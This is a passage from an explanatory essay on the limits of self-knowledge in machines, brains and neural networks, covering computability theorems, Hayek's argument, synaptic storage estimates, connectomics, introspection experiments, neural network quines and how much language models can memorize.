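A larger predictor could predict D correctly by running it, but the same construction then yields a slightly larger program that the new predictor predicts incorrectly. The space hierarchy theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, generalizes this idea to memory. When the available memory grows by more than a constant factor, programs can solve problems that no program could solve before. The theorem describes how memory needs grow with the size of the input, so it does not give the exact number of bits at which a particular machine fails to predict itself.

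Takács reports a related argument by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who holds that the contrary box is Turing's halting problem in another form. On this view, the box only has to be able to run the predictor's procedure and then do the opposite, so nobody needs to tell it the prediction. A predictor outside the universe that used the same procedure would therefore fail as well.

### Limits that remain with unlimited memory

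Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but this result applies to programs with unlimited memory. The question can be decided for a machine with fixed memory and no outside input. A three-bit machine, for example, has eight states, so after eight steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. An outsider can find out whether an n-bit machine stops by simulating it for up to 2ⁿ steps, using n bits for the simulation and n more to count the steps. For a 1,000-bit machine, this takes only about 2,000 bits of memory but could take about 10³⁰¹ steps, which is too many to carry out in practice.

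Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to what programs compute. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it returns 0 for every input. The same holds for any other property of input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. As with halting, particular programs can still be easy to decide. The program "return 0" clearly returns 0 for every input, and a program that obtains its own text could contain a correct proof about what it computes.

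Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic and simple enough for a machine to list, then some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from it. His second theorem, which bears more directly on self-knowledge, shows that such a set of axioms cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that reasons only from these axioms therefore cannot prove that its reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. Extra memory would not help, because no such proof exists at any length. A stronger set of axioms can prove that the original set is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency either.

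None of these theorems prevents a machine from having a complete description of its mechanism. As Svozil points out, a system can obtain one through the recursion theorem and still be unable to predict some of its own behaviour. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves similar limits for physical devices that observe, predict or remember, and these hold whatever the laws of physics are.

An outsider with more memory helps with some of these problems and not with others:

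| Task | Can a larger outsider do it? |
|---|---|
| Record which of its 2ⁿ states an n-bit machine is in | Yes, with n bits |
| Predict the contrary box | Yes, by keeping the prediction from it |
| Predict D, the program that defeats P | Yes, by running it |
| Decide whether any given n-bit machine will stop | Yes, given enough time |
| Decide whether any given program with unlimited memory will stop | No |
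| Prove every true statement of arithmetic from one such set of axioms | No |

### A theorem about all physical systems

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, reach a much more sweeping conclusion. They model a finite system that interacts with its environment across a boundary, where every exchange of information has to pass through a fixed number of bits. Inside the system are what they call quantum reference frames. A reference frame is a physical standard that gives a measurement its meaning, as a metre stick does for lengths, and here the term also covers the processing of the result. In this discussion "measuring process" will do. Their theorem has four clauses:

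- A system cannot use a measuring process to find out that process's own size, how many boundary bits it reads, or its complete input–output behaviour.
- It cannot use the process to find out these things about any of its other measuring processes either.
- It cannot find out the size or input–output behaviour of a measuring process in any other system, up to and including its whole environment.
- If the system consists of two parts, neither part can find out these things about the measuring processes in the other.

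The proof of the first clause resembles the counting argument. A process that reads a fair number of bits takes more bits than that to build, so it does not read enough bits to count its own parts. The second clause holds because one process does not have access to everything another reads. The last two hold because the inner workings of another system, or of another part, lie beyond the boundary.

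Fields, Glazebrook and Levin acknowledge that, for classical systems, their theorem follows from a result that the mathematician Edward Moore published in 1956. Moore studied black boxes, machines that an experimenter can investigate only by sending inputs and observing outputs. He showed that no finite series of such tests can establish what function an unknown box computes. Suppose a box has a button and a light, and the light has come on at each of 1,000 presses. The box may contain a counter that will keep the light off at press 1,001. Further presses can't rule out a counter that acts later still, unless the experimenter knows how many states the box has.

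Moore also found that one test can destroy the information another test needs. For example, suppose a box starts in state P, Q or R and has two buttons and a light. Button 1 turns the light on only if the box is in P, and button 2 does so only if it is in R. After the first press, the light stays on or off permanently. If someone presses button 1 and the light stays off, the box started in Q or R, and no later press can reveal which. Pressing a different button on each of two identical boxes in the same starting state would identify that state, but a machine testing itself has only one copy.

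Their theorem applies Moore's result to a system that investigates itself, so it assumes the system is a black box to itself. That is reasonable for a system that can learn about itself only by measurement, but it doesn't hold for a program that has a copy of its own text, supplied by its programmer or by Kleene's construction. Such a program can count the characters in its text and report its exact size. Storing that number takes little room, since ten bits are enough for 1,000.

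Fields, Glazebrook and Levin state that their theorem rules out building self-models from observations and testing them against observations, but does not rule out self-models themselves. They infer that self-models can only be rules of thumb. That inference does not hold for mechanisms, since a quine's description of its own text is exact. Their claim about testing is stronger, since a quine's printout gives no sign that someone has added a line to the program. A machine can sometimes discover that its self-model is wrong by predicting its next output and getting a different one, but a run of correct predictions cannot prove the model complete.

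They consider the objection that a system might have the program for one of its processes, and reply that, by Rice's theorem, the system still could not in general determine the program's input–output behaviour. But Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and a system inspecting itself needs to understand only one. Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, while their own theorem is about finite systems. An outsider can in principle work through every state and input of a finite machine, but the machine lacks the memory and time to do this for itself.

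They also apply the theorem to artificial neural networks. Each weight affects only its own connection, so no unit has access to the network's layout or to the function it computes. They conclude that a network cannot represent whether it is being trained or used, even if a signal carries this information, because the signal would be constant within each mode. But a signal that is 0 during training and 1 during use does distinguish the two, and a designer could feed it to the units as an additional input. The theorem also does not settle how much partial information about itself a network can use, including whether a language model can notice changes in its own activations, which has to be tested by experiment.

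Their final conclusion is that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", in humans and in every other system. To confabulate is to make up an explanation while believing it to be true. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that self-knowledge gained by measurement is incomplete. A record can be incomplete without containing anything false. When the three-bit machine records A and B, it loses C, but what it records about the state it was in is correct. A theorem about missing information cannot establish whether people or networks invent explanations of themselves, because that depends on how they produce those explanations.

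## The human brain studying itself

Pugh's saying about the brain comes without an argument, but the economist Friedrich Hayek gave one in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on how the brain produces the mind. He concluded that a brain can learn the general principles of how it works but can never explain its workings in detail.

### Hayek's argument

Hayek starts with a theory of perception, in which a nerve impulse gets its sensory quality, such as red or cold, from its place in the brain's network of connections rather than from anything in the impulse itself. That place determines what other impulses it will set off, so perceiving something means sorting it into a class with everything else that has the same effects.

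Explanation is a more elaborate kind of classification. To explain an event, the brain builds a model of it from classes it already has, and the model shows how the outcome would change if part of the event changed.

The argument turns on his next premise, that a classifier "must possess a structure of a higher degree of complexity" than the things it classifies. Hayek measures complexity by counting. Suppose a machine sorts objects under n headings, and each object either falls under a heading or doesn't. The object's complexity is n. But the machine has to respond differently to every combination of headings, and there are 2ⁿ of those. With three headings, such as red, round and heavy, the object scores 3 and the machine scores 8. (Hayek's own formula is 2ⁿ⁺¹, twice the correct number, but the slip doesn't affect his argument.)

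One of his examples is a machine that sorts objects by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths even though each object has only one. Another is a calculator whose largest number is 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways to reach that total by adding two different numbers, 499,999,999 ways to reach 999,999,998, and so on. The number of different sums the calculator can do is therefore far larger than any number it can represent.

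Hayek argued that a system can fully explain only things less complex than itself. If so, no brain can fully explain itself. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it couldn't fully explain itself either. Hayek thought the limit applied to single mental processes too, because each one gets its character from its relations to all the others. Explaining one completely would therefore require explaining the whole mind.

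A brain can reach only an "explanation of the principle" of its own workings. Hayek uses this phrase for an explanation that covers what all things of some kind have in common without predicting the details of any one of them. Most people know roughly how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed, but could not predict exactly how fast a particular clock will run. Physicists know how waves form and travel, but they will probably never predict the shape of one wave at one spot on the ocean. Anyone who wants more detail about a clock can add it to the model, but Hayek held that people will never get beyond the principle when explaining the brain.

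### Testing the complexity premise

Hayek's premise compares the number of properties an object has with the number of responses a classifier can give. The gap between them disappears when both are measured in bits. Three yes-or-no properties take three bits to record, and a machine with eight possible responses also needs only three bits to hold any one of them. Similarly, an electronic ruler that distinguishes 1,000 lengths can store its reading in ten bits. A classifier also needs some machinery for sorting, but that machinery doesn't have to grow as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of properties.

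The calculator can also do more than Hayek allowed. The number of sums of two different numbers that it can display is 500,000,000 squared, or 250,000,000,000,000,000. This number has 18 digits, so a nine-digit display could show it in two halves. Someone who knows the pattern can specify it with only the number 500,000,000 and an instruction to square it.

Only the weaker result about finite machines holds, which is that a machine cannot store a record of its complete state in just part of its memory. It can still contain a full description of its mechanism, as a quine does. Hayek also argues that a complete model of the world would have to include a model of how the model relates to the world, then a model of that, and so on forever. This is the same regress as in Royce's map, and it applies only to exact copies.

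The Polish philosopher Marcin Gorazda (2013), in *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego Część II* ("Limits of Scientific Explanation, Part II"), broadly accepts Hayek's reasoning but points out that it depends on treating the mind as a computing device that sorts stimuli and is built from cells that are either active or at rest. If thinking turned out to be continuous or not a computation, the theory would need revision. The measure of complexity works for a simple abstract classifier, where someone can list the relevant features, but not for something like a society, where nobody knows which features to count.

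Gorazda mainly objects to the demand for a complete explanation, because explanations answer particular questions, such as why inflation is 3.5 percent rather than 1 percent, and nobody expects them to answer every possible question. Hayek concedes that, strictly speaking, all explanations are explanations of the principle and differ only in how general they are. Gorazda therefore treats explanation as a matter of degree. He suggests that the more something depends on the human mind, the less detail people can give in explaining it, with the motion of a solid body at one end of the scale and the mind itself at the other.

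That scale seems doubtful. The weather does not depend on anyone's mind, yet it is very hard to predict. Lillicrap and Kording say scientists should be able to model the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns well, because the problem it solves is simple. Hayek could reply that a reflex is not a mental process in his sense, but the brain certainly produces it.

Hayek also allowed an exception that considerably weakens his conclusion. People who understood only the principle might still build a machine that reproduces a brain's behaviour and predicts what that brain will do. He compared this to building a calculator that solves problems nobody has solved. His limit therefore applies to a brain that has to do all the explaining inside itself.

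### How much a synapse can store

A brain trying to explain itself unaided would have to fit the explanation into its own memory. The standard hypothesis, which *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* traces to the psychologist Donald Hebb, is that the brain stores memories mainly in its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Stronger synapses, which affect the receiving neuron more, are also physically larger, so synapse sizes roughly indicate how much synapses can store.

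*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) reports measurements of synapses in a block of rat hippocampus about six thousandths of a millimetre across. The hippocampus is a region involved in forming memories. Sometimes the outgoing fibre of one neuron makes two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it.

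In 17 pairs of synapses made by one fibre on the same branch, ten from this block and seven from two other animals, the two sizes were nearly identical, typically varying by about 8 percent. When one fibre made synapses on two different branches, the variation was 39 percent. The largest synapses in the block had about 60 times the volume of the smallest, as measured by the bulbs on which they sit. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range holds about 26 sizes if neighbouring sizes must be distinguishable 69 percent of the time. Since log₂ 26 is 4.7, each synapse can store 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 percent leaves 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

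Setting a size this precisely takes time because a synapse often fails to pass on a signal. The same team calculated that a synapse responding to one signal in ten has to average over 1,306 signals, which takes about 22 minutes at one signal per second.

Later estimates are somewhat lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) found 24 distinguishable sizes and estimated storage at 4.1 to 4.59 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* reports only five sizes and 2 bits in another part of the hippocampus. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, estimate 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals.

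These figures describe what someone with a microscope can distinguish, and a brain may be able to recover less. The review *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) puts storage in models of recognition memory at about one bit per synapse.

### The size of a wiring list

Describing a connection takes much more than 4.7 bits. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 2^36.32 (Nowinski, 2024, *On human nanoscale synaptome*), so naming one takes about 36 bits. If a list groups connections by the neuron they come from, each entry needs to name only the target. Even so, a brain that used the strength of every synapse to store this list could record only about an eighth of its connections, with no memory left for anything else.

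The table gives totals for the whole brain, assuming 4.7 bits per human synapse and 10,000 synapses per neuron. Because two neurons share each synapse, this gives 430 trillion synapses. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| | Bits per synapse | Whole brain, in petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in synapse sizes, at 2 bits | 2 | 0.11 |
| Memory in synapse sizes, at 4.7 bits | 4.7 | 0.25 |
| List of target neurons | 36.3 | 1.95 |
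| Nowinski's shorter wiring table | 72 | 3.87 |

Nowinski's table is longer because it also identifies the contact point on each neuron and rounds every entry up to whole bytes. With only 1,000 synapses per neuron, every total would be a tenth as large, but the list still wouldn't fit because the memory would shrink by the same factor.

The list can be shorter if it leaves out the order of each neuron's targets, which carries no information. It then only has to identify which k of the N neurons receive connections, which takes about k × log₂(2.718 × N/k) bits. For a neuron with 5,000 outgoing connections, this reduces the list from 36.3 bits per connection to 25.5.

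Local wiring reduces the shortage further. If all 5,000 of a neuron's targets were among its nearest 100,000 neurons, listing them would take about 5.7 bits per connection, only slightly more than a synapse's size can store. This assumption is favourable, since many neurons also connect to distant regions, but it shows that the eightfold shortage comes from treating every neuron in the brain as an equally likely target.

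Regular patterns can replace parts of the list. *A Phenomenological Theory of Spatially Structured Local Synaptic Connectivity* offers a compact formula that uses two neurons' shapes and relative positions to estimate how many contacts they make. The formula is useful for typical numbers, but it can't identify which neurons actually connect.

The brain may also store information in its wiring. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts both a synapse's strength and the choice of where to grow it as storage. According to *The fate of hippocampal synapses depends on the sequence of plasticity-inducing events*, the sizes of individual synapses fluctuate dramatically over hours and days. Long-term memories might therefore depend on which connections exist rather than on how strong they are.

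If so, the brain has far more memory than the table shows, and its wiring is its own record, like the text in the one-copy quine. Unlike the quine, which can read its text, a neuron has no way to look up which cells it connects to. A brain that grew new connections to record its wiring would also change that wiring, just as the three-bit machine changed its state by recording it.

### Maps kept outside the brain

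Neuroscientists can record a nervous system's connections outside their own heads. A complete map of these connections is called a connectome. Researchers spent a decade tracing the first one by hand, for *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. By 2021 others had mapped eight more worms in two years (Jain and Lichtman, 2026, *From Pixels to Minds*). One worm's wiring would take up about 16 kilobytes if each connection were written as a pair of nine-bit addresses.

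A complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, covering well over 100,000 neurons and millions of connections. The largest human map that Jain and Lichtman describe covers one cubic millimetre of cortex from a patient with epilepsy, about a millionth of a human brain. It showed much stronger connections between some pairs of neurons than anyone expected, as well as knotted fibres. As of early 2026 nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain either, though many laboratories were working towards it.

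The data for that cubic millimetre take up 1.4 petabytes. Nearly all of this is microscope images, which record every membrane in the tissue, and software then has to trace the fibres and find the synapses. The wiring alone would take up about 4 gigabytes, a millionth of Nowinski's 3.87-petabyte table for the whole brain. Images of a whole brain at the same resolution would take up about 1.4 million petabytes, over 300,000 times as much as the table.

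The main obstacle to a human connectome is therefore imaging the brain, not storing the result. Nowinski cites an estimate that imaging a human brain with the method used for the fly would take 17 million years. Newer X-ray methods might reduce this to a few years.

A finished map would still leave a lot unexplained. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for decades, but Jain and Lichtman write that a full account of how it produces the worm's behaviour "has been elusive". The map leaves out the chemicals neurons release and how the receiving cells respond to them. Some of these chemicals can change how an entire circuit behaves without visibly changing the wiring.

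Jain and Lichtman propose judging understanding by whether people can use a map to simulate a circuit, predict the effects of damaging it and generate realistic new wiring. The simulator of the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied already does the first two, but they didn't learn from it what the parts were for.

### What a community can know

In an interview with the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts for Nautilus, Lichtman compared the brain to New York City. People have plenty of information about the city, but too much happens there at once for anyone to say "I now get New York City". He thought the same would be true of the brain, and that scientists should aim to describe it rather than understand it. Guitchounts was uneasy about this, because every description leaves things out and choosing what to leave out already takes some understanding.

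Lichtman also wondered whether, as a rule, no machine can produce output more sophisticated than itself. Von Neumann's design shows that a machine can at least build another machine as sophisticated as itself and attach a full description of that machine.

The comparison with New York also suggests the reply that a group of people can know something none of its members knows. No one person knows how the whole city works, but engineers know the water mains, dispatchers know the train timetables, and each can ask the others or look things up. Hayek himself made this point about economies in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that knowledge of supply and demand is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them act on it without anyone having all of it.

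Hayek's argument about the brain doesn't make the same allowance. Gorazda notices that Hayek moves almost imperceptibly from explanation as a model in one person's brain to explanation as a theory that people share. The limit Hayek derives applies to the model in the brain. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory of the brain to science as a whole and treats scientific knowledge as more than the sum of individual scientists' contributions.

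Sharing the work removes the storage problem. At 36.3 bits per connection, eight brains could hold a plain list of one brain's connections, and so can a data centre. But sharing doesn't guarantee that anyone will put the right parts together. If explaining a decision means considering a million connections at once, a thousand specialists who each understand a thousand of them won't help much unless they can summarise their parts for one another.

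### Learning rules as a shorter explanation

Lillicrap and Kording recommend summarising the brain by its rules of growth and learning rather than its wiring. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define an artificial network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which are much harder to understand than the code. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of brains, where the rules may be far easier to understand than the wiring that results.

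Their reason is that most of what a brain knows comes from the world, and much of the world follows no rule. People know, for example, that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns carry them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No principle of brain function implies these facts, so a complete description of an adult brain would have to include them all. The genome contains at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, and much of that is repetitive or unrelated to the brain. The plain list of target neurons takes about 2.6 million times as many bits as the genome.

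Some neuroscientists hope for an intermediate description of the brain, similar to temperature, which summarises the motion of many gas atoms in one number. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complex abilities because, unlike the interchangeable atoms of a gas, each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

In Hayek's terms, a learning rule provides an explanation of the principle. It explains how any brain that uses the rule comes to know things, and it lets people predict what would happen if the rule or the experience were different. Explaining why one person fears dogs would also require knowing what happened to that person. Lillicrap and Kording concede that someone may yet find a short description of a trained network, or that brains may be more modular than artificial networks and so easier to describe. They expressed their pessimism about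 trained weights in 2019, and researchers have since produced large catalogues of what the parts of artificial networks respond to.

The neuroscientist Mark Humphries has other reasons to doubt that complete understanding is possible. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, he argues that it would require three things: a finite amount to know about the brain, physical access to all of it, and the ability to understand it. Even if each has a probability of 0.79, the chance of all three is 0.79³, or about 0.49. The 0.79 is only illustrative, and multiplying is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier requirements being met.

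Humphries's doubt about the first condition applies to everything, not just brains. He takes it from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that every good explanation raises a new question about why things are that way. His doubt about the second condition is more specific. Recording most of a brain's neurons with light would take so many photons that they would heat the tissue and change how the neurons fire. Von Neumann had the same worry about examining a running machine, and more memory would not solve this problem. Humphries suggests that neuroscience could settle for predicting the brain well enough to repair it.

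### Causes that take two bits to state

People can also be wrong about themselves when the correct answer is very short. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected evidence of this. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

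The experimenters then asked people for their reasons. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when asked directly whether it might have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

Lack of memory cannot explain the shoppers' mistake, because naming one of four positions takes two bits and every shopper could see where the chosen pair lay. The brain apparently produced the choice without making its cause available to the part that answers questions.

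Some of those who denied that position influenced them may have been right. If position had no effect, about a quarter of people would still have picked the pair on the right, and the experiment can't identify which individuals were influenced. The question may also have missed the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers look from left to right and hold off on the first items they see. If so, the real cause was the order of viewing, which is just as short to state as position.

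Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior using common beliefs about what causes such behavior. In other experiments, they described the situation to outsiders and asked what would influence someone in it. The outsiders' guesses closely matched what participants reported about themselves, including the participants' mistakes.

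## Neural networks trained to reproduce or predict themselves

Researchers can train an artificial network to report facts about itself and correct each wrong answer, because they have a record of what the network did. There was no such record of the shoppers' brains to check their explanations against.

A network cannot have a separate output for each of its weights. If the last layer takes in 100 numbers and puts out 50, that layer alone has 5,000 weights, and each extra output adds another 100. Chang and Lipson (2018) avoided this problem in *Neural Network Quine* by building a network that takes the index of one weight as input and outputs that weight's value.

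### A network that reports its own weights

Their network has 20,100 weights and a single output. Given the index of a weight, it outputs a value for that weight, so reading out the whole network takes 20,100 queries.

Chang and Lipson entered the index as a one-hot encoding, a list of 20,100 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the weight's position. Entering it as an ordinary number, such as 4,812, works badly because a network's output can change only so much between nearby inputs. Its outputs for 4,812 and 4,813 would be nearly the same, though the two weights may be very different.

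The longer input brings back the original problem. Connecting 20,100 inputs to 100 units takes 2,010,000 connections. If the network had to report those too, the list of indices would grow, and so would the number of connections. Chang and Lipson gave these connections fixed random strengths that the network does not have to report. Each index in effect gets its own random code of 100 numbers. The network therefore describes only about 1 percent of the numbers it uses, much as a Python quine leaves out the interpreter. However, a short program can generate random strengths like these from a single starting number, so the network leaves out less information than that percentage suggests.

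The measure of error is the sum of the squared differences between answers and weights:

L = Σ (f(c) − w_c)²

Here w_c is the value of weight c, and f(c) is the network's prediction of that value. Before training, L was 90.16, so the typical error was √(90.16/20,100), or about 0.067 per weight.

Training is awkward because each update to the weights also changes the values the network has to output. Chang and Lipson held the target values fixed during each pass through the indices and updated them afterwards. The best of the standard gradient methods they tried, Adamax, reduced L to 32.10 after 100 passes, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.040. They also tried hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the change if the error falls. Hill climbing needed about 5,000 passes to match the error that plain gradient training reached in ten.

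A method called regeneration worked much better. It replaces every weight with the network's prediction of that weight, runs one pass of ordinary training, and repeats. After ten rounds L was 0.86, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0065.

A network whose weights are all zero also predicts itself perfectly, because it outputs zero for every index, but this solution is useless. Regeneration without the training passes soon led to this "zero quine". A low error is therefore not enough to show success. If all the weights had shrunk to about 0.0065, a network that always output zero would also have had an error of about 0.86. Chang and Lipson report that the weights kept magnitudes normal for a network when the training passes were included, so their result appears to be real, though the copy is not exact.

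The zero quine shows how this task differs from memorising a fixed list. Training can move the network's outputs towards its weights or its weights towards its outputs, and any set of weights that makes the two match is a solution.

### Adding a second task

Most networks must also perform another task, which restricts the weights they can have. Chang and Lipson trained a slightly larger version, with 21,100 weights, both to output its own weights and to recognise handwritten digits. It correctly classified 90.41 percent of the 10,000 test images, compared with 96.33 percent for an identical network trained only on digits.

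Chang and Lipson conclude that self-replication takes up a significant part of the network's capacity. But the network also replicated itself poorly, with an error that rose after the first few passes and kept rising as the network improved on the digit task. This may be due to the training method rather than a lack of capacity. The method treats the weights to be reported as fixed during each pass, so it ignores how much harder they become to report when the digit task changes them.

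### Later self-replicating networks

Each copy serves as the original for the next, so errors can build up. According to *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025), neural network quines became infertile after some generations. The paper describes a 2021 remedy that trained networks as "sinks", so that a copy with slightly wrong weights tends to return to the right ones. The paper's own networks generate altered copies of themselves and evolve without gradient training.

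Networks can reach much smaller errors on an easier version of the task. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) reports that Gabor and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on their own weights and reached errors of at most 10⁻⁷, usually without the weights collapsing to zero. These networks receive each weight's current value along with its position, and the correct output is that same value. Each network therefore only has to copy a number from its input, like the copier in von Neumann's machine, whereas Chang and Lipson's network has to produce the number from the index alone.

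Exact replication is possible in networks that are designed rather than trained. In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, Norton (2026) designed a network whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and whose units are either on or off. This network stores other networks in its state as lists of records and runs them. One stored network of 143 records reads its own description, builds a copy of itself, copies the description and hands over control. Norton proved that it does this without error in every generation. Each record takes 26 bits, of which 18 are addresses and four encode the two weights. The network that runs the records does not reproduce, and its weights do not change, just as von Neumann's machine did not reproduce the rules of its grid.

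In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had a small language model reproduce by writing a training program instead of listing its weights. Given the prompt "Let there be life!", the model outputs a 1,791-byte program that, when run, creates a new model and trains it to output the same program. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 outputs were exact copies, and none of the altered copies could reproduce.

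The model has 1,185,409 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 2,600 times as much space as the recipe. The recipe specifies how to learn the weights but not their values, which is the kind of description Lillicrap and Kording recommended for brains. It is short here because the recipe is also the only training data. A recipe for a useful language model would have to include the text the model learned from.

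*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that network quines are hardly self-replicating, since they depend on outside machinery for training and copying. Hintze's model, which outputs instructions for making a network like itself, also needs outside machinery, including Python and software that runs those instructions. Hintze answers that no known organism builds itself unaided either, and that viruses depend on their hosts for nearly everything. The more important limit for self-knowledge is that the model can output these instructions but not any of its own weights.

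### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to predict part of their own state, rather than the weights that form part of their mechanism. They took networks that classify images or text and added outputs that had to predict the activations of one or more hidden layers. Training minimised the classification error plus the mean squared error of these predictions, with the second term multiplied by a number that set the importance of self-prediction.

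They did this for three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, sorting small colour photographs into ten categories, and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. They trained each version ten times and compared it with a network trained only to classify. Before measuring a network's complexity, they removed the extra outputs so that the networks they compared had the same structure.

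One measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrower spread means that more weights are close to zero, where they have little effect. The other was the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, which Premakumar and colleagues interpret as the effective number of dimensions of a trained network. It depends on how much room the weights have to move before the network's error rises by a small amount ε. Suppose a network has two weights and its error is w₁² + w₂². The settings with an error below ε form a disc of area πε, and because the area is proportional to ε¹, the RLCT is 1. If the error is w₁² alone, the second weight has no effect and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to ε^½, so the RLCT is ½.

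Both measures were lower with self-prediction on all three tasks. The RLCT generally fell further as self-prediction counted for more, though for the photographs the spread of the weights did not follow this pattern. The paper gives the sizes of these reductions only in graphs. Accuracy changed little in most cases and rose slightly for the film reviews. The exceptions were digit networks with only 64 or 128 hidden units, which failed to learn their main task when self-prediction counted 20 or 50 times as much as at the lowest setting.

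The RLCT results are less certain than they look in the graphs, because nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for networks like these. Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by random sampling and chose the settings partly by looking at the resulting curves. A standard check on the sampling also gave a poor result, which they attribute to a fixed step size.

### Becoming easier to model

A network can improve its self-predictions either by predicting its activations better or by making them more predictable. Suppose a unit's activation varies between 0 and 10. A constant prediction of 5 can be off by as much as 5. If training narrows the range to between 4.9 and 5.1, the same prediction is off by at most 0.1, although the predicting part has learned nothing new.

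A network can therefore make its self-description fit by shortening it instead of adding storage, like the three-bit machine that used only four of its eight states. Doing so gives up states the system could have used for something else, which may be why the smallest digit networks failed. The result does not conflict with the counting proof, because the extra outputs are outside the layer they predict and nothing predicts them.

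Readers raised several objections in comments on the team's LessWrong post, *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*. One reader suggested that a network could predict zero for every activation while training pushed the activations towards zero. That would amount to penalising large activations, which can simplify a network without a self-model. The team agreed that a direct comparison would be useful and planned to run one.

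Another objection was that the digit networks could predict their hidden layer by copying it, since that layer feeds directly into the outputs that predict it. A weight of 1 from each unit to its own prediction, and 0 everywhere else, would make every prediction perfect without simplifying anything. The team found that training moved towards this solution but did not reach it, and suggested that training got stuck in a local optimum. That seems doubtful, because for any fixed set of activations this kind of error has no local optimum worse than the best one. More likely, some units' activations rose and fell together, in which case many other weights would predict them equally well.

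A later commenter noticed that the paper gives no accuracy for the self-predictions, so readers can't tell how good the self-models were. The commenter also suspected that the networks were larger than their tasks required and that self-prediction merely used up the spare capacity.

In the 2026 position paper *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues write that Premakumar and colleagues demonstrated that networks trained to predict themselves are better at predicting others and become more predictable to others. But Premakumar and colleagues only proposed this. Their experiment involved no other agents, and the position paper adds no new data.

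### How many bits a language model can store

A language model uses its weights to process text, so it can't shrink them towards zero to make them easy to report. To recite them, it would have to memorise them as an arbitrary list. Whether the list fits depends on how much information each weight can store, which is less than the number of bits a computer uses to represent it.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random text to measure how much a model can memorise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a string carried 704. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. They calculated how many bits the trained model would save in encoding the strings, and added more strings until the total saving stopped growing. For a model with 6.86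 million weights, the saving levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings.

The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight on average. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits stored nothing. These figures are lower bounds, since models might store more with a better training method.

Newer measurements are mostly lower. With a similar method, *Linger and Lose* (2026) found 3.0 to 3.3 bits per weight in models of 10 and 25 million weights, and 2.5 to 2.7 at 50 million. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per weight, also a lower bound, for weights added to a trained language model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78, using random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits. The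 lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who tested models on made-up facts.

If a model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, a list of its weights takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes.

| Estimate | Bits per weight | Storage, in billions of bits | Share of the list that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 28.8 | 22.5% |
| *Linger and Lose*, at 50 million weights | 2.5–2.7 | 20–21.6 | 16–17% |
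| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 16 | 12.5% |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 6.2 | 5% |

Even on the highest estimate, the model could memorise less than a quarter of the list, and doing so would leave no storage for language. Making the model larger would not help, as in the earlier bit count. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the evidence, since Morris and colleagues measured storage of random strings in models with at most 20 million weights, and this model has 8 billion.

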